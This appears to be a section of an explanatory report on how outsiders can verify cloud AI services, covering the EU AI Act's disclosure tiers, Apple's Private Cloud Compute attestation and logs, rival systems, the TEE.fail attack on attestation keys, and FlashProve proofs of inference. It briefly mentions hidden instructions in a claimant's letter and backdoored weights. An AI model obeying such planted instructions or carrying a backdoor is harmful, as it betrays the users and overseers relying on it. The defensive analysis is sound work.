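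Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument but is right that copying is hard to undo. A company can replace a stolen password, as Kerckhoffs's rule assumes, but it can't take back what a rival's model has learned. The argument is strongest for reasoning, which a competitor can collect in bulk. It is much weaker for a notice that a model has changed, which is valuable to customers and gives a copier almost no useful information.

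Both sides can sometimes get part of what they want. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning so that it still informs readers but is less useful as training data. It tests this by training models of several sizes on the original and rewritten versions and comparing the results. For security, the rewrite would also need to keep any sentence that reveals an attack, such as one mentioning the hidden instruction in a claimant's letter.

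### Different documents for different readers under the EU AI Act

Another compromise is tiered disclosure, which gives more detail to readers who need it and can keep it confidential. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) takes this approach for general-purpose models, the kind behind most generative AI platforms.

| Reader | What the model's provider must supply | Examples of contents |
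|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content | Main datasets and the largest sources of scraped web pages |
| Developers who build on the model | Documentation for integrating it | Abilities and limits, permitted uses, input formats, type and origin of training data |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Full technical documentation | Design choices, training methods, computing power and energy used |

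Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, authorities receive a model's number of weights to two significant figures, while developers receive only a broad range. The Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets. Providers of free, open-source models must publish the summary, but they do not have to prepare the second and third documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

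These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

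The middle tier is the hardest to keep confidential. A popular model may have thousands of developers building on it, and an attacker who can open 24,000 false accounts can probably pose as one of them. A provider therefore has to assume that competitors will read whatever it gives developers. The Act lets providers protect trade secrets in this documentation, but leaving out more makes it less useful to honest developers.

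The documents also describe a model in general, so they would be more useful to the insurer for choosing a model than for investigating an incident. They don't include the reasoning behind a particular answer, but the provider could keep the full reasoning for a limited time and let an independent investigator read it after a serious failure, without publishing it. The documents don't let a customer check that the model answering today is the one they describe, either.

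## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: letting outsiders check what software runs

A customer who sends a prompt to a cloud service normally has to trust the operator about which software will process it and what will happen to the text afterwards. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which replaces part of that trust with evidence. PCC is the server side of Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, and handles requests too demanding for the device.

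### Why encryption is not enough

A server running a language model must decrypt the user's words because the model has to compute with them, whereas a messaging service's servers only pass texts along and can leave them encrypted from one phone to the other. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, would remove the need to decrypt, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) says it does not yet scale to large language models.

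Once the text is readable on a server, it can leak without anyone meaning harm. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives some ordinary examples. An update adds a log that captures personal data. An engineer investigating a fault records thousands of requests at the load balancer, the program that spreads traffic across servers. An administrator backs up a live machine during an outage and copies users' data with it. Neither the customer nor an outside researcher would notice any of this.

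Apple set five requirements for PCC.

| Requirement | What it means | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use personal data only to answer the request, then delete it | Keeping prompts, even for debugging |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits back every privacy promise | Relying on staff policy, or on outside components that could record traffic |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff cannot bypass the protections on a running server | Remote command shells and software added in an emergency |
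| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one user without attacking the whole system | Steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that live servers run it | Showing auditors one version and running another |

These rules make faults harder to investigate. PCC has no general-purpose logging, and only predefined, reviewed measurements can leave a server. If the insurer's assistant ran on such a system and sent a claim file to a stranger, the operator would have no copy of the exchange, so the insurer would need to keep its own. The operator would also have no stored prompts to search for signs of an automated jailbreak.

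### How a request reaches a server

1. Apple finishes a new version of the server software and computes its measurements, which are hashes of the code. It enters them in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, and publishes the software image for researchers.
2. A server starts up. It runs only code that Apple has signed, and a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, guards the key that decrypts requests. The server produces an attestation, a signed statement that links its public key to the measurements of the software it has loaded.
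3. The user's device asks for available servers. Its message travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address from Apple. The load balancer replies with a small selection of servers.
4. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation. It encrypts the request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log.
5. One of these servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. At every restart the Secure Enclave picks new random keys for the server's data storage, so nobody can read anything left over from before.

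A build attestation describes how somebody made a file, whereas the attestation in step 2 describes what a particular machine has loaded.

The device must also show that it is entitled to use the service without revealing whose it is. It does this with a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature goes through to the token inside, but the signer never sees the token and can't recognise it later.

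The small selection in step 3 limits what an attacker gains from one compromised server. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each device encrypts its request to 20 of them. One compromised server could then decrypt about 0.2% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose.

A user's device may trust a release before outside researchers can examine it. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its log entry, or once a relevant update is available if that is sooner. Apple is still committed to the release it logged, because the image it later publishes must match the measurements in the log entry.

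### The hash tree behind a public log

A device could check the log by downloading all of it, but that becomes impractical as the log grows. Logs of this kind usually rely on a hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. Take a log with four releases, A, B, C and D, and a hash function H:

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)

root = H(p, q)

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that C is in the log, somebody gives the device two hashes, d and p. The device computes c from C, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q. If the result matches the published root, C is in the log. Changing one byte of C would change c, q and the root, and nobody can feasibly find other values that lead to the same root.

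Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of releases the log can hold, so k hashes are enough for 2ᵏ entries. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, while a list of all the fingerprints would take up 32 million bytes.

The tree also lets outsiders check whether the operator has changed earlier entries. If the operator adds four more releases to the log, the new root is H(old root, s), where s is the combined hash of the new entries. Anyone who saved the old root needs only s to check that the new log still contains the old one. If the operator had removed B, H(old root, s) would not match the new root.

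An operator could still keep two logs, one for researchers and another for a victim that includes a malicious release. Each log would pass its own checks, so people have to compare the roots they have received to catch the deception. PCC's anonymous requests should help, because it is hard to show a false log to one person without knowing which requests are theirs.

### A flaw that a researcher found with Apple's tools

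In October 2024 Apple gave the public the tools to examine PCC. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to list releases, check the transparency log's consistency, download the software, start it in a virtual machine and modify it. Apple has published source code for some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations and the one that filters the servers' logs. Researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, which is slower.

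Apple also offers rewards for flaws.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that gets request data out of the protected area | $250,000 |
| Access to such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a faulty deployment or setting | $50,000 |

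In 2026 a researcher called Drinor earned $150,000 for a flaw found with the virtual environment. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Drinor's account. The first program to run when a server starts has full control of the machine and unpacks bundles of software. It did not check the file names inside the bundles, so a specially written name could place a file outside the intended folder. Drinor used this to change a setting and redirect the server's operating measurements to an outside machine.

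According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026), these measurements included token counts, timings and workload identifiers but not the full text of prompts. Apple fixed the flaw on its own servers, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it.

The attestation would not have revealed such an attack, because the server was running genuine Apple software, including the flaw, and the attacker had altered a settings file that the measurements did not cover. Other systems have similar gaps. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) point out that attestations of protected virtual machines cover only what the machine loaded at startup, not its later state.

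Publishing the source code did help with the repair. A function that was supposed to validate the bundles' configuration was empty, and Sentry notes that this was visible in the code Apple had published. On a closed service, only Apple's staff could have noticed. Researchers still cannot inspect some parts of PCC, such as the process that prepares servers for use, so Apple commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls for that process.

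### Gemini technology and Google's data centres

PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's own data centres until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company used the technologies behind Google's Gemini models to build its newest Apple Foundation Models, which run on devices and in the cloud. The Google Cloud servers handle the hardest work, such as complex reasoning and tasks that require tools. Nvidia says these servers use its Blackwell graphics processors. PCC also still runs on Apple's chips.

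The new servers rely on confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory so that the host computer's software can't read it. The processor also signs attestations for the virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia has extended the idea to graphics processors.

Apple added further protections because it did not want to depend on these features alone. The attested software includes the host system underneath the virtual machine. Google Cloud says the two companies built this host system as open source so that outsiders could inspect it. A second append-only ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in PCC. For components that could leak user data if compromised, chips from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software. Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

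Apple phased in these protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them. It promised to publish the software, as it does for its own servers, and to let selected researchers work on live machines.

### What other systems let outsiders check

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run Gemini models on sensitive data from users' devices. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger with hashes of the application programs on its servers. But Google's internal systems checked the attestations of the underlying machines against internal reference values and gave a secret key to each server that passed. A phone would connect to any server with such a key, so users relied on Google's own check. Google listed outside inspection of the evidence as a future improvement.

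The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system before launch and found that timing differences in the relay that hides users' addresses could, under certain conditions, reveal who the users were (The Hacker News, 2025). Google considered the risk low because the traffic of many users would obscure the pattern.

In September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. Google also plans to let Private AI Compute remember information between sessions, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. Even so, a compromised server could read far more from a user's decrypted history than from a single request.

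A much smaller company, sol pbc, runs models for its journal application, solstone, on rented machines in Microsoft's cloud. *Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the user's device checks signed evidence from the AMD processor, the Nvidia graphics processor and a virtual security chip that records what the machine loaded. If any check fails, the device sends nothing. The values the device accepts are part of the open-source application, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version, which partly replaces a public log.

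| System | How a device decides to trust a server | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | It compares the server's attestation with a public log | All production software as compiled programs, some source code, a virtual server |
| Google Private AI Compute, 2025 | It requires a key that Google issues after an internal check | Hashes of application programs, a summary of an audit |
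| Google Private AI Compute, 2026 plan | It verifies the server software itself | A public record of the software, audit results |
| solstone | It compares hardware evidence with values built into the application | The application's source code, including the accepted values |

The insurer could not run its claims assistant on PCC, which serves only Apple Intelligence, but it could rent confidential machines. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes open-source tools from Google Cloud that encrypt a prompt on the customer's side so that only an attested server can decrypt it. Customers of Google's Confidential Space service can also have Intel verify attestations, so that Google is not verifying its own service. Another possible supplier is Cohere, a Canadian company that says its Model Vault product hides customers' data even from Cohere. The company plans to release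 the serving software for independent auditors to check, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

The protected hardware offers little assurance unless the customer's software performs the check. When Cure53 (2026) audited ExpressVPN's AI service, which runs on such hardware, it found that the code to verify attestations was missing and rated this a high-severity flaw. Without that code, users could not tell an impostor's server from a genuine one.

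### Stealing the keys that sign attestations

An attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how to steal such keys from current Intel servers, and other secret keys from AMD servers. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. SecurityWeek reports that the parts cost under $1,000.

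The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but The Hacker News (2025) explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same value in the same location always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose a memory location holds either 0 or 1, and the attacker knows it held 0 when the interposer recorded 5F3A. Whenever 5F3A reappears there, the attacker can tell that the value is 0 again without breaking the cipher. Intel (2025) describes this technique as building a dictionary that translates encrypted values into plain ones.

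The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors by observing them in this way. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one and read whatever users send to it. The stolen keys also let the researchers defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which relies on the main processor's attestation. TEE.fail works on machines with DDR5 memory, whereas two attacks published shortly before it, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with the older DDR4.

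Intel replied that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets* reports that AMD took the same position and that nobody had seen the attack used outside the laboratory. According to SC Media, neither company plans a fix. The researchers suggested software countermeasures, though these could be expensive and complex.

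The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who fears remote hackers and trusts the data centre. It's much less satisfactory for a customer who wanted protection from the data centre's owner, who can open the machines. An attacker also doesn't need to enter the data centre to get a key, because one from a second-hand processor may be enough to impersonate a protected server.

PCC's ledger of machines should block that last attack, since a second-hand processor would not be on the list. A stolen Intel key should also not be enough to fake attestation for the most sensitive components, because chips from two manufacturers have to attest to them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a related check for other services that would prove where a confidential machine is running as well as what it runs.

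Apple photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution during manufacture and fits a tamper switch. An outside observer monitors the checks Apple makes when the machines reach the data centre. TEE.fail describes attacks on Intel and AMD processors, so its results are little evidence of how well Apple's chips would resist similar attacks.

The problem remained unsolved in 2026. In September the company OPAQUE released a draft standard that instead uses attestation to protect a developer's weights from the customers who run them. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the authorised hardware or from a thief who has extracted the key. The standard's 91 public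 tests also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors, so passing them does not show that a real machine is secure.

An attacker who stole Apple's signing key could sign a version of the PCC software that copied every prompt. Devices would still refuse that version until its measurements appeared in the public log, so the attacker would have to leave a permanent record. But researchers might not recognise the record as suspicious for up to 90 days, because genuine releases can also appear in the log before Apple publishes their images.

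### Checking the model as well as the software

Apple protects its model files against tampering the same way it protects its code, which makes it hard for an intruder to swap the weights unnoticed. As with any signed model, the approved weights could still contain a backdoor, and the model could still follow an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter.

Outsiders have few ways to test for such problems through PCC. Apple's virtual research environment lets them run demonstration models, which show how the software handles a request but not how the production model would answer it. In its 2024 assessment, Trail of Bits called the design exceptional but said the security of cloud models is an unsolved research problem when an auditor has access only to the model.

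Customers may soon be able to confirm which model answered them without trusting any hardware keys. In November 2026 Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves mathematically that a specific model generated a given reply. Before serving requests, the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that commits it to particular weights without revealing them. The proof then shows that the reply came from those weights.

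Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing it takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally. The team wrote a machine-checked proof that the protocol is sound, but does not promise that the program matches the protocol exactly.

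With that much extra computation, no provider would prove every reply, but occasional checks could be practical. If a customer demanded proof for one reply in 1,000, total computation would rise by about 7%. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies, 50 random checks would have a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, chance of catching it. This works only if the provider can't tell in advance which replies the customer will check. FlashProve also doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, so a customer with confidential claim files would still need protected hardware.
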